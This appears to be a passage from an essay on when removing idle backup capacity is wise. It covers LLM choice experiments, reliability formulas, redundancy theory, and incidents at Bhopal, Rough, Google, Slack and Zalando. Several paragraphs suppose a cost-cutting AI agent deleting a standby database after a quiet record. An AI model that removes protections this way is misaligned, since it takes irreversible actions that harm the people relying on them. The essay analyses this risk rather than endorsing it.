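In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave this kind of repeated choice to people and to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose between two options 100 times without knowing the odds. After every choice, they saw what both options had paid.

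Two of the tasks closely resemble the decision whether to keep a standby. In both, one option always paid zero. In the first task, the other option was like removing a standby because it brought a small gain in most rounds and a large loss in a few. In the second, the other option was like keeping a standby because it brought a small loss in most rounds and a large gain in a few.

| | Like removing a standby | Like keeping a standby |
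|---|---|---|
| Payoff in 90% of rounds | +1 | −1 |
| Payoff in 10% of rounds | −10 | +10 |
| Average payoff | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| How often people chose it | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full history in each prompt | 74% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary chat | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, full history in each prompt | 90% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary chat | 82% | 49% |

People and models both tended to choose the worse option in both tasks. All four versions of the models took the gamble that resembles removing a backup more often than people did. In the other task, Gemini did worse than people and GPT-4o mini did better. The mistakes made little difference, because the options' average payoffs differ by only 0.1 a round. That makes the tasks a severe test compared with the running example, where the standby prevents $2.50 of loss for every dollar it costs.

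The models also relied more on recent results than people did. On average, their choices matched the rule "pick whatever did best last time" in 78% to 91% of rounds, compared with 67% for people. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the gamble in the next round, then returned to it in the round after that. People were least wary three rounds after the loss and then grew warier, which Horowitz and Plonsky attribute to a search for patterns. The models favored recent results even when every prompt listed the whole history, which they could have averaged. An agent that behaved like this would buy a standby the month after an outage and cancel it soon afterward.

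Newer models do much better with the same kind of information. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models and 360 people, who were given either stated odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The models fell into two groups. Leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much as someone maximizing the average payoff would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference.

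Replacing the odds with a list of payoffs made every leading model less likely to choose the option with the best average payoff. The shift was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Most open reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, also shifted a lot. Unexpectedly, people chose slightly better from the lists than from the stated odds.

Calculating more accurately doesn't help a model when its data contains no failures. The rarest outcome Ge and colleagues tested had a 10% chance, so a list of 20 payoffs would omit it only 12% of the time, and a list of 100 almost never. With a 1% monthly failure rate, a list of 20 months has an 82% chance of containing no failures. A model that calculates perfectly from such a failure-free list will remove the standby. Other tests use even more frequent failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are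 Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept coding jobs they had about a 50% chance of completing.

### Does it help that models have read about failover?

A language model has read manuals, textbooks and accounts of outages, so it can know what a standby is for without ever seeing one used. This is a good reason to expect it to treat standbys better than a simple reinforcement learner would. If the prompt gives the 1% failure rate and the $500,000 loss, the model only has to multiply them, and the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested are good at decisions of this type. Without the exact rate, a rough guess may be enough. The standby pays for itself if the primary fails more than once in 21 years on average, and a model that has read about real databases might well guess that it does.

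The calculation also depends on what an outage would cost this company, which the model can't get from general reading. If the cost were $50,000 instead of $500,000, the primary would have to fail about once every two years for the standby to pay for itself. Someone has to tell the model what the database supports, or let it check.

Having the right information also doesn't guarantee that a model acts on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied models moving through simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated the models' beliefs from the models' own reports and internal activity, and found that these often reflected relevant information more reliably than the models' actions did. A grid world is very different from a company's cloud account, but the result is a reason to watch what an agent deletes as well as ask it what standbys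 are for.

Models pick up some behavior from text by imitation. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The models showed more loss aversion in their own choices when the summary reported a stronger effect, even where the research described it as a bias. In another test, the models adopted people's preference between two currencies of equal value, though less often when doing so cost them more.

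Imitation could therefore lead an agent to keep standbys, like the people described in engineering manuals, or to delete idle machines, like those described in guides to cutting cloud bills. An agent assigned to cut costs is more likely to have text like those guides in its prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested gambles and currencies, so we can only guess whether models imitate advice about servers in the same way.

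Further training could also counteract what a model has read about failover if the tasks never include a failure, as in the AWS cost review that Hu and colleagues built. An agent that keeps notes could build up a similarly quiet record at work. After a year, its notes might list 30 idle machines it removed, the savings from each, and no incidents. If 29 were abandoned test servers and one was a standby, the notes would probably look the same for all 30. The agent would then have a year of apparent success to weigh against what it had read.

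## When is removing a backup the right decision?

An agent is sometimes right to delete a standby. The standby in the running example is worth $3,000 a month only if it always takes over when the primary fails. Real standbys break while idle, and some events disable both machines at once. Either problem can make the standby worth less than its $2,000 fee, and neither appears on the bill or in a utilization chart.

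### Standbys that break without anyone noticing

A standby can stay broken for years because nobody is using it, whereas customers notice a broken primary within minutes. Downer (2009) gives an example from the Boeing 737 in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of redundancy in aviation. The aircraft's rudder control had two slides, one that did most of the work and one in reserve. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration objected that the reserve slide could break unnoticed and the aircraft could then keep flying for months or years "a single failure away from disaster".

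Reliability engineers estimate how often a standby is dead from two numbers: λ, the rate at which it breaks, and τ, the time between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the usual formula for industrial safety equipment. Suppose a test at time zero found the standby in good order. The chance that it has broken by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small

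The primary could fail at any point between tests, so the useful figure is the average of F(t) over the interval:

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

On average, a fault that appears between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval. The formula applies when the standby breaks at a constant rate, tests catch every fault and repairs take little time.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies similar reasoning after a real failure. If a component wore out gradually and nobody can establish when it failed, NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) tells analysts to count it as unavailable for half the time since it last worked, plus the repair time. If the last run caused the damage, perhaps because someone shut the machine down incorrectly, they count the whole period.

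Suppose the standby database silently breaks once in ten years on average, so λ is 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, λτ/2 is 5%, close to the exact figure of 4.8%. The standby then prevents about $4,760 of expected loss a month instead of $5,000, which leaves about $2,760 after its fee.

Without tests, the chance that it works keeps falling:

| Years since anyone last saw it work | Chance that it still works | Expected monthly loss prevented | Value after the $2,000 fee |
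|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 | 90% | $4,524 | $2,524 |
| 5 | 61% | $3,033 | $1,033 |
| 9.2 | 40% | $2,000 | $0 |
| 15 | 22% | $1,116 | −$884 |

After about nine years the standby costs more than it is worth, so an optimizer that removes it then saves the company money. Testing it would usually be better, though. If the test costs a few thousand dollars and any fault is cheap to repair, the company again has a standby worth $3,000 a month.

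Tests can look wasteful for the same reason standbys do. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a component that fails about twice in a million hours. If it were tested once a year, it would take about 56 years on average for a test to find a fault. The database standby breaks much more often, but nine out of ten of its yearly tests would still find nothing wrong. An optimizer that judged tests by the number of faults they found would probably cut them, and the standby would then lose its value year by year.

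### Failures that disable both machines

On August 28, 2023, the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped working. According to NATS, the company that runs it, the cause was a flight plan containing two different waypoints with the same name. The primary system could not process the plan safely and went into a fail-safe mode, and so did its backup. The Stack reports that both went down within 20 seconds and that the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. The backup was in a separate place, with its own power and data feeds, but BTW Media notes that it ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. It would probably have kept working through a power cut at the main site, but it couldn't process the flight plan that had stopped the primary system.

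This was a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause, such as the awkward flight plan, from the coupling factor, the shared property that exposes both machines to it. Coupling factors include shared software, a shared location, the same procedures and the same maintenance staff. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost several engines because the same crew had serviced all three and refitted the oil lines without the rings that prevent leaks.

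The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect only that component. The second covers events that disable every component in the group. So β is the probability that a failure of the primary also takes out the standby. If the standby is otherwise perfect, it prevents (1 − β) × $5,000 of expected loss a month, which has to exceed the $2,000 fee:

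(1 − β) × $5,000 > $2,000, so β < 60%

If more than 60% of primary failures also disable the standby, even a perfectly maintained one costs more than it saves.

The usual estimates of β are much lower than that. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions that gives values from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the type of equipment. An older checklist goes up to 30%, and at 30% the standby would still be worth $1,500 a month after its fee. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in the IEC checklist seem arbitrary. The checklists are also meant for industrial safety equipment. If a company's database fails mostly because of bad software updates, and the company installs every update on both machines at once, its β could well be above 60%.

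Such a company might do better to change the standby than to delete it, for instance by updating it a day later than the primary. Engineers also practice design diversity, which means building the backup to a different design from the primary. Downer reports that experiments found this safer than identical copies, but less safe than it would be if the parts failed independently.

Common causes also limit what a second standby can add. Let u be the chance that both standbys are dead when the primary fails. For two identical standbys tested at the same time, Rausand and Lundteigen give

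u ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

With yearly tests, λ = 0.1 and β = 10% (the share of standby faults that disable both standbys), both standbys are dead 0.27% + 0.5%, or about 0.8%, of the time. A single standby is dead 5% of the time, so the second one prevents only about $210 of expected loss a month but costs $2,000. An optimizer is right to remove it, as in the earlier example of two standbys, and would still be right if β were lower.

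The beta-factor model is cruder for large groups because it assumes that a common cause disables every component. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares models that have the same β for every pair of components. In the most stressful scenario for a 30-component system, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. The NRC's reactor models use a more detailed method that separately estimates how often two, three or more components fail together.

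### Landau's defense of duplication

Governments have also long had to decide whether duplication is wasteful. The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opens with a flight that had some kind of rudder failure. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau calls an airliner "a very redundant system" and argues that this makes it reliable and adaptable. The pilot could improvise because the functions of other parts overlapped enough with the rudder's, even if none of them was a spare rudder.

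Landau also argues that redundancy helps an organization discover its mistakes. He treats every plan as an experiment, and an agency that pursues only one plan can't tell whether another would have worked better. In an organization with the "absolutely minimal number of parts", he says, "error could not be detected". Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post on US defense spending, quotes this passage and applies the argument to the F-35 fighter, a single program with no rival to measure it against.

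Landau's point about error applies to some computer backups. If two copies of a database disagree, at least one is wrong, and a company with only one copy might never discover the error. The $5,000 in the running example doesn't include this benefit.

However, duplicate agencies can react to each other. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier work took each agency's behavior as given. In his model, agencies choose how hard to work and which policy to pursue, and their preferences may conflict with those of the politician who set them up. A second agency might compete with the first, or each might leave the work to the other. An organization that wants the benefits Landau describes therefore has to consider how the duplicates will affect each other's behavior.

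### Sagan's warning about adding more

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, examined the problem of behavior in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the facilities less safe and described three ways this might happen.

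One is that every added component brings a new chance of a failure that ruins the whole system. An extra guard might be working for the attackers. Sagan also uses aircraft engines to explain this, and Downer works through a version with deliberately exaggerated numbers. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on any one engine. Downer compares two engines with four, and the same assumptions also give figures for one and three:

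| Engines | All engines fail | At least one explodes | Aircraft lost for either reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The second engine makes the aircraft much safer, but the third and fourth make it more dangerous. Boeing has used very different probabilities to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines than with more.

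The software that controls failover to a standby database can switch at the wrong moment or leave both machines acting as the primary. If this caused a $500,000 outage about once every 14 years, or in 0.6% of months, it would cancel the standby's entire $3,000 monthly gain.

Sagan's other two mechanisms depend on how people respond to redundancy. In social shirking, each person takes less care because others are checking too. Don Norman, a design researcher, gives a possible example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, yet it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though he offers no direct evidence. In overcompensation, people take more risks because they feel protected. A database team might test its updates less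 carefully because it has a standby to fall back on.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan's result depends heavily on the numbers he assumed. Bunn starts from Sagan's model of shirking, in which a single guard is 75% effective and every added guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is then most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100%.

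Bunn also points to effects in the opposite direction. Guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away, so a larger force might be more willing to fight. A larger force can also have two people present for every critical task, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage. There were no public data on how strong these effects were, and Bunn suggested measuring them with mock attacks. He noted that Sagan's argument was a warning to think carefully, not a recommendation against adding guards.

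*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force. Security got worse when the model included infiltrators, and shirking wasted effort and made infiltration a more serious problem. Overcompensation alone did not make extra guards backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation shows that the mechanisms can work as Sagan described under certain assumptions, but not how often they do. The paper also summarizes replies from Yellman, who thought Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls, and Apostolakis, who doubted that guards count as redundant parts at all, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone.

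Landau and Sagan disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Landau objected to cutting an organization down to its minimum, and Sagan objected to adding more protection without asking how the parts affect one another. Both positions are compatible with keeping one standby and deleting the second. Sagan's argument doesn't justify an optimizer in cutting backups generally, because it depends on how a particular backup could cause harm, and the bill doesn't show that.

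### What idle resources cost

The standby costs $24,000 a year. If spending the same money on something else, such as better testing of software updates, would prevent more than $60,000 of expected loss a year, the company should do that instead, even though the standby would still look like a good purchase compared with doing nothing.

A hot standby draws power all the time, while a cold one that is switched off draws almost none. A company that can tolerate a slower recovery can therefore save most of that energy without giving up the protection.

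Idle machines also add to the attack surface, the places where an intruder could try to get in. Even a well-run standby that gets its security updates holds a second copy of the customers' data. Suppose a theft of that data would cost $10 million. If the extra copy raised the chance of a theft by 0.03 percentage points a month, it would add $3,000 a month in expected losses and cancel the standby's value. That increase is invented, and a company would struggle to estimate the real one, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

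Unused software needs maintenance too. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built a system called SCARF to delete unused code and data, which removed more than 100 million lines of code over five years. Meta argues that when a feature is built for a large event that happens once every few years, deleting it and building something new for the next event is usually better than keeping the unused code, because deleted code needs no maintenance.

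This is a good argument for a scheduled event, since engineers know the date and have time to rebuild. It doesn't apply to a standby that has to take over within minutes of an unexpected failure. The same reasoning can justify removing some backups. If the company could build a replacement database from stored copies in a few hours, and an outage of that length cost only $100,000, the standby would prevent $1,000 of expected loss a month but cost $2,000. The company should then remove it, as long as the stored copies are usable.

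Besides checking for recent activity, Meta's system traces which parts of the code depend on others. It blocks automatic deletion when it finds signs of use, although engineers can override the block. A standby named in the failover code might therefore count as a dependency even if it had carried no traffic for years.

### The facts that settle the question

Putting the pieces together, a backup is worth keeping if

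p × L × (1 − β) × a > c

where p is the monthly chance of a failure that the backup covers, L is the loss without it, a is the chance that it works when needed, apart from common causes, and c is its full monthly cost. Only failures it covers belong in p, so accidental deletions don't count for a hot standby. The table shows how far each fact would have to change, with the others held at their original values, before removing the standby became the cheaper choice.

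| Fact | Original assumption | Remove the standby if |
|---|---|---|
| Failure covered | Breakdown of the primary | No failure would bring it into use |
| Rate of that failure | 1% a month | Below 0.4% a month |
| Cost of an outage | $500,000 | Below $200,000 |
| State of the standby | Certain to work | Less than 40% likely to work |
| Independence | No shared failures | More than 60% of primary failures disable both |

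These limits apply only if the company cares about nothing but its average cost. But a small firm that could not survive a $500,000 loss might reasonably keep a standby that loses a little money on average, just as people buy insurance.

The facts also have to be considered together. Suppose the primary fails in 0.7% of months, an outage costs $400,000, the standby is 85% likely to work, and 20% of primary failures disable both machines. Taken alone, each figure comfortably favors keeping the standby. Combined, they mean the standby prevents an expected $1,904 in losses a month, which is less than the $2,000 it costs.

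## What happened when people and automated systems removed capacity that looked unneeded?

In real cases, nobody knows all of those figures exactly. People who remove protection usually have a budget, some recent readings and an opinion about how likely trouble is, and a program may have only the readings. At a chemical plant in Bhopal and a gas store in the North Sea, people gave up protection whose purpose they knew. At Google, Slack and Zalando, software removed capacity or records that were still in use.

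### Bhopal, 1984

A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide owned a pesticide plant at Bhopal, in central India. The plant used methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that heats up when it reacts with water, to make its product. A refrigeration system kept the stored MIC cold to slow this reaction, and an alarm sounded if a tank became too warm. According to AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, vent lines led from each tank to a scrubber and a flare tower, which were meant to destroy escaping vapor.

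By 1984 the plant was losing money. JPT, a petroleum engineers' journal, reports that sales were far below forecasts and that the pesticide cost four times as much to make in Bhopal as in the United States. The company had decided to close the plant and ship it out of India, and the plant was on its last production run.

In June 1984 the Bhopal plant shut down the refrigeration for its methyl isocyanate (MIC). According to a timeline in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (1985), a chemical engineers' journal, the MIC then stayed at about 15°C to 20°C until December. Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, kept its MIC at or below 5°C. With the refrigeration off, Bhopal's temperature alarm would presumably have sounded all summer, so the staff disconnected it, although they could have reset it to a higher temperature.

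On October 23 the plant stopped making MIC and put the scrubber's pump on standby, so someone would have to start it by hand. With production stopped, there was less everyday need for a scrubber, but 183,000 pounds of MIC (83 tonnes) were still in storage. That figure comes from Union Carbide's own investigation, which a campaign website quotes in *UCC's Report*. The flare tower was also out of service, but to repair a corroded pipe rather than to save money.

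On the night of December 2, water got into one of the tanks. The MIC heated up, the pressure rose, a safety valve opened and the gas spread over the city while people slept. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and mentions unofficial estimates above 16,000. The plant never restarted, so nobody had to decide whether to restore the protections.

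Refrigeration would probably have helped. Union Carbide's investigators thought colder MIC would have reacted more slowly and "considerably extended the time available for corrective action". The scrubber might have made little difference, since, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), it could not have handled so much MIC even if it had been running. The plant's water curtains reached only 10 meters, too low to reach gas leaving the scrubber's 30-meter stack. Switching everything back on would probably have given workers more time to respond, but might not have prevented the disaster.

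People still dispute how the water got in. IChemE leaves open whether someone failed to isolate a pipe properly or sabotaged the tank, and Union Carbide has long blamed sabotage. The cause matters less here because cold storage slows the reaction wherever the water comes from.

The motive for the refrigeration shutdown is also uncertain. *The Crime of Union Carbide*, on the same campaign website, calls it a cost-cutting measure, but the site is partisan and accuses the managers of crimes. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) states that the plant had moved the refrigeration to another area. Both accounts could be true, because reusing equipment saves buying more.

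Of these cases, Bhopal is the closest to one in which protection was removed because it seemed wasteful. The plant let safeguards go out of service while its tanks still held the dangerous chemical they were meant to contain. But the evidence that it did so to save money is circumstantial, and some of the safeguards were out of service because of poor maintenance.

### Rough, 2017

Britain's largest gas store, Rough, is a depleted gas field under the seabed, 18 miles off the Yorkshire coast. Energy companies pumped gas into it in summer and took it out in winter, and it could supply about 10% of national demand on a peak day. Rough was slack rather than a standby because companies used it every year. Its owner, Centrica, earned money from the usual gap between summer and winter prices, and the country also benefited from the reserve.

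By 2017 the gap had narrowed. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Rough gas storage undertakings review* (2017) reports that it had been under 13 pence per therm (a standard quantity of gas) since 2011, had recently been 6 to 7 pence, and looked likely to stay below 8 pence until at least 2021.

The wells were also wearing out. Each had an inner pipe that carried the gas and further barriers around it to contain a leak. When Centrica tested 21 wells, the second barrier failed in eight. In one, it gave way below 500 pounds per square inch, while the gas in the reservoir was at about 2,200. In a different well, the inner pipe had corroded. If both faults had been in the same well, the third barrier would have had to hold pressure above its safe limit.

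Centrica concluded that only new wells and rebuilt platforms would make storage safe, which would cost about £1 billion and take five years. It had considered cheaper measures, such as constant monitoring and emergency venting, but these would have dealt with leaks only after they began. In June 2017 it decided to end storage permanently and sell the remaining gas. Mothballing the site would have required leaving that gas in the rock to keep water out and spending money on the failing wells.

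Centrica needed the Authority's consent to close Rough, because it had promised regulators in 2003 that it would offer Rough's capacity to other companies. An investment firm objected that the store was strategically important and asked for a public consultation. The energy ministry replied that Britain had enough other sources of gas and that it was "content" to see Rough close, given that public money might be needed to save it. The Authority released Centrica from its promises that December. In the inequality p × L × (1 − β) × a > c, the aging wells had lowered a, and the cost of repairing them had raised c.

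A severe test came on March 1, 2018, during a cold spell that the British press called the Beast from the East. The average wholesale price of gas peaked at more than 372 pence per therm, up from about 50 pence earlier in the year. In *Oral evidence* (2018) to Parliament's Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, witnesses disagreed about the reason. Roddy Monroe, who chaired the storage operators' trade group, said more storage would have prevented the spike. National Grid's director of operations said gas had kept flowing through the national pipelines. An official added that the Netherlands had about three times Britain's storage and 40% of Britain's demand, yet the most expensive Dutch deal that day cost nearly three times as much as the most expensive British one. The Dutch had exported some of their stored gas to Britain, so a country that pays for storage may protect its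 neighbors as much as itself.

Oliver Rix, a consultant, had modeled government support for a new long-range store and found a small, uncertain net benefit. The government decided against the support, and the energy minister of the time said this would save customers £750 million over ten years. At the hearing, Rix said he thought that figure included only the costs of the support, not the benefits.

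Monroe cited an older estimate that Rough saved each household £16 to £20 a year by lowering winter prices. Across about 27 million households, that is £430 million to £540 million a year. A £1 billion repair could therefore have looked worthwhile to customers but not to Centrica, which would have received little of that benefit. However, much of the customers' gain would have been a loss to gas sellers, who earn less when prices fall.

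After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European gas prices reached record highs. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, criticized the "short-term thinking" behind the closure of the Rough gas storage site (New Statesman, 2023). Lord Callanan, a minister, told the House of Lords that it was "easy to be wise after the event" and that keeping Rough open would have added to gas bills (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

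In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Natural Gas* (2022), another minister said that a study by Cambridge Economic Policy Associates had found that the closure had little or no effect on supply or price. Yet in 2018 an official had told the committee that the study was about physical supply, and Monroe had complained that it covered only half the question.

Centrica reopened the Rough gas store in October 2022 with room for about 30 billion cubic feet. Sharecast News reports that further engineering work raised this to 54 billion, enough for about six days of average national use. The original store held about 135 billion, or 15 days' worth. Even at full size, it could have reduced short price spikes but not covered a shortage that lasted all winter.

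Rough's revival may be nearly over. Centrica injected no gas in the summer of 2026 and expected the site to be almost empty by winter, producing less than 2% of what a rebuilt store could deliver (Centrica, 2026). The North Sea Transition Authority has allowed Rough to operate until April 30, 2027, and Centrica does not intend to ask for more time. Its chief executive told investors that the company had kept the old site going to preserve the option of rebuilding, but was "coming to the end of the road" (Job, Chourasia and Bora, Reuters).

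In October 2026, *Britain faces looming energy crisis* (Gnana, 2026) reported that British gas storage was less than half full. According to a staff memo described in EconoTimes' *Centrica Says Hundreds of Jobs at Rough Could Be at Risk* (2026), the government turned down a short-term arrangement for the winter at the end of November and put off its full response until next year. Centrica now estimates that redeveloping Rough would cost £2 billion. It wants government support, so its warnings aren't disinterested. National Gas, which now runs the pipelines, describes storage in *Understanding gas storage* (2026) as one supporting source among several.

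Centrica and its critics agreed that Rough was useful, but disagreed about what the reserve was worth and who should pay for it. Half its wells were in doubt, so closing it may have been the right decision in 2017, despite what happened in 2022.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a general explanation of accidents like Bhopal in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured daily work as moving within a space with three boundaries: financial failure, an unacceptable workload, and accidents. Managers push work away from financial failure by asking for lower costs, while staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the accident boundary. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but only while the campaigns continue.

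People notice when they are close to the financial or workload boundary, because losses appear in the accounts and tired staff complain. The accident boundary is much harder to see in a plant with several layers of protection. If one layer is lost, the others still function, and the work seems as safe as before.

A hypothetical example shows how hard the danger can be to see. Suppose a dangerous event, such as water entering a tank, happens once every ten years on average. There are four independent safeguards, and each fails to stop the event from causing an accident 10% of the time.

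| Safeguards in place | Average time between disasters | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100,000 years | 99.99% |
| 3 | 10,000 years | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1,000 years | 99% |
| 1 | 100 years | 90% |
| 0 | 10 years | 37% |

Removing three of the four safeguards makes a disaster a thousand times more likely, but the plant will probably still go a decade without one. Each time a safeguard is removed and no disaster follows, the earlier removals seem safe too.

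Rasmussen argued that accidents such as Bhopal happen because cost pressure steadily moves an organization toward unsafe operation, not because unrelated errors coincide. Bhopal fits this well, since the refrigeration, the alarm and the scrubber went out of use over several months, each for a reason that made some sense at the time. The Rough gas storage site fits poorly, because its owner made one explicit decision after two years of tests and a regulator reviewed the evidence in public.

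Rasmussen's model is a diagram without measurements, so it is easy to apply after an accident but hard to test beforehand. Many organizations cut costs for years without a disaster, and nobody holds inquiries into those cases. Rasmussen advised making the boundary of safe operation visible and helping people learn to work near it, instead of trying to eliminate every error. This advice also applies to software, where an automatic cost rule exerts the same pressure every day. Plant operators become more careful after a near miss, but the rule stays the same unless someone changes it.

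### Google's login service, 2020

Google limits how much storage each internal service may use, and software adjusts these quotas automatically. In October 2020, engineers registered the User ID Service, which handles the credentials of everyone with a Google account, with a new quota system. They left parts of the old system in place, and those parts wrongly reported the service's usage as zero.

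The quota software therefore treated the service as needing less storage, and cut its quota when a grace period expired. According to Google's incident report, quoted at length in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), this led to an outage on December 14. The account database is spread over several machines, and one of them, the leader, coordinates every update. With too little quota, the leader could no longer write, and most of the data the service read was soon out of date. The service rejects outdated data for security reasons, so people couldn't log in.

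The outage lasted 47 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*, and affected Gmail, YouTube, Google's office programs and its cloud customers. Nearly all programs that customers ran on Google's cloud also could not send readings to Google's monitoring service. The cut in quota stopped updates to the whole database, a common-cause failure that spreading the database over several machines did not prevent.

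Google already had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but none covered a report of zero load for a single service. According to IT World Canada, Google then promised to review its quota software so that it couldn't make worldwide changes so quickly, to catch wrong settings sooner, and to make the database better able to withstand failed writes.

At least six weeks passed between the engineers' change and the outage. The grace period gave people time to find the error, but users noticed no change, so nobody had a reason to look. A delay is more useful if it comes with an alert, or with a small, reversible cut whose effect is visible immediately.

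The quota software removed capacity that one of the busiest services in the world was using. The outage is good evidence that a faulty measurement can produce a reading of zero, but it did not involve standby capacity or a judgment that protection was wasteful.

### Slack's web servers, 2021

January 4, 2021, was the first working day of the year for many users of Slack, a workplace messaging program. Traffic rose overnight from its lowest level of the year to one of its highest. According to Slack, a network hub that AWS managed for it could not grow fast enough and began to lose data. Slack's web servers then spent more time waiting for replies, so their processor use fell.

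For example, suppose each server in a group has ten worker threads, each thread handles one request at a time, and every request needs 0.05 seconds of processor time. A request normally takes 0.2 seconds because the thread also waits for data from other machines. At ten requests a second per server, each processor is busy 50% of the time and an average of two threads are in use. Then the network slows, and each request takes 2 seconds. All ten threads are now occupied, but together they finish only five requests a second, so processor use drops to 25%. A rule set to keep processor use at 50% would then remove half of the servers, even though half of the requests are already going unanswered.

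Slack's autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers as demand changes, removed some web servers when processor use fell. Engineers investigating the fault were logged in to some of those servers and were cut off. They switched off the automatic removals.

The autoscaler also tracks how many threads are in use, and that number soon rose sharply. Between 7:01 and 7:15 a.m. Pacific time, it tried to add 1,200 servers. The program that prepares new servers was working over the same bad network and hit two limits, one on open files and one set by AWS. Many servers started but couldn't do any work, and they used up the maximum number that Slack allowed. Slack was usable again by about 9:15, though slow. The network returned to normal by 10:40, after AWS engineers manually enlarged the hub.

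The removals made the outage worse but did not start it. Slack also had trouble seeing what was happening because its dashboards depended on the same failing hub. Afterward, Slack planned to move the dashboards next to their database, test the server-preparation program under heavier loads, and review its autoscaling rules. It also set a reminder to ask AWS for more network capacity before the end of the next holiday season.

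One existing safeguard, "panic mode," worked well. A load balancer shares requests among servers and normally avoids any that fail a health check. When many fail at once, Slack's load balancers ignore the checks and send requests to every server. This mode allows for misleading health checks, whereas the rule for processor use did not allow for misleading measurements.

*Slack's Jan 2021 outage*, a software engineer's commentary in Surfing Complexity, points out that because operators work hard to keep systems away from their limits, they get little practice at handling them there. Designers of automatic rules likewise mostly see them run in ordinary conditions. Slack's servers were in use, like Google's storage, so removing them did not discard a backup. But the outage shows that a failure can lower utilization just when the capacity matters most.

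### Zalando's address records, 2022

The online shop of Zalando, a European fashion retailer, went down for a few hours in November 2022 because of one extra letter. *Tale of 'metadpata'* (Ocytko and Roccia, 2024) describes the incident from inside the company. Zalando used a program to set up and close its many AWS accounts according to a configuration file. While changing the settings for a test account, an engineer accidentally turned "metadata" into "metadpata".

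The program used the "metadata" field to work out which accounts should exist. When it couldn't find the field, it produced an empty list. Its rules marked any account missing from the list for closure, so it began to delete all the accounts.

The program removed DNS records, which tell computers where on the network to find a website or service. Customers couldn't reach the shop, and most engineers couldn't reach their accounts or the tools they needed for repairs. Some staff copied records temporarily saved on their own computers before they expired. Others restored the essential tools by hand, then the core systems, then the shop. The deletion program had meanwhile run into an error, which limited the damage.

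Before the incident, Zalando had sped up deletions to save money. The typo would have been dangerous anyway, but faster deletion left less time to stop it. The program deleted the DNS records by mistake, not because anyone had judged them to be waste.

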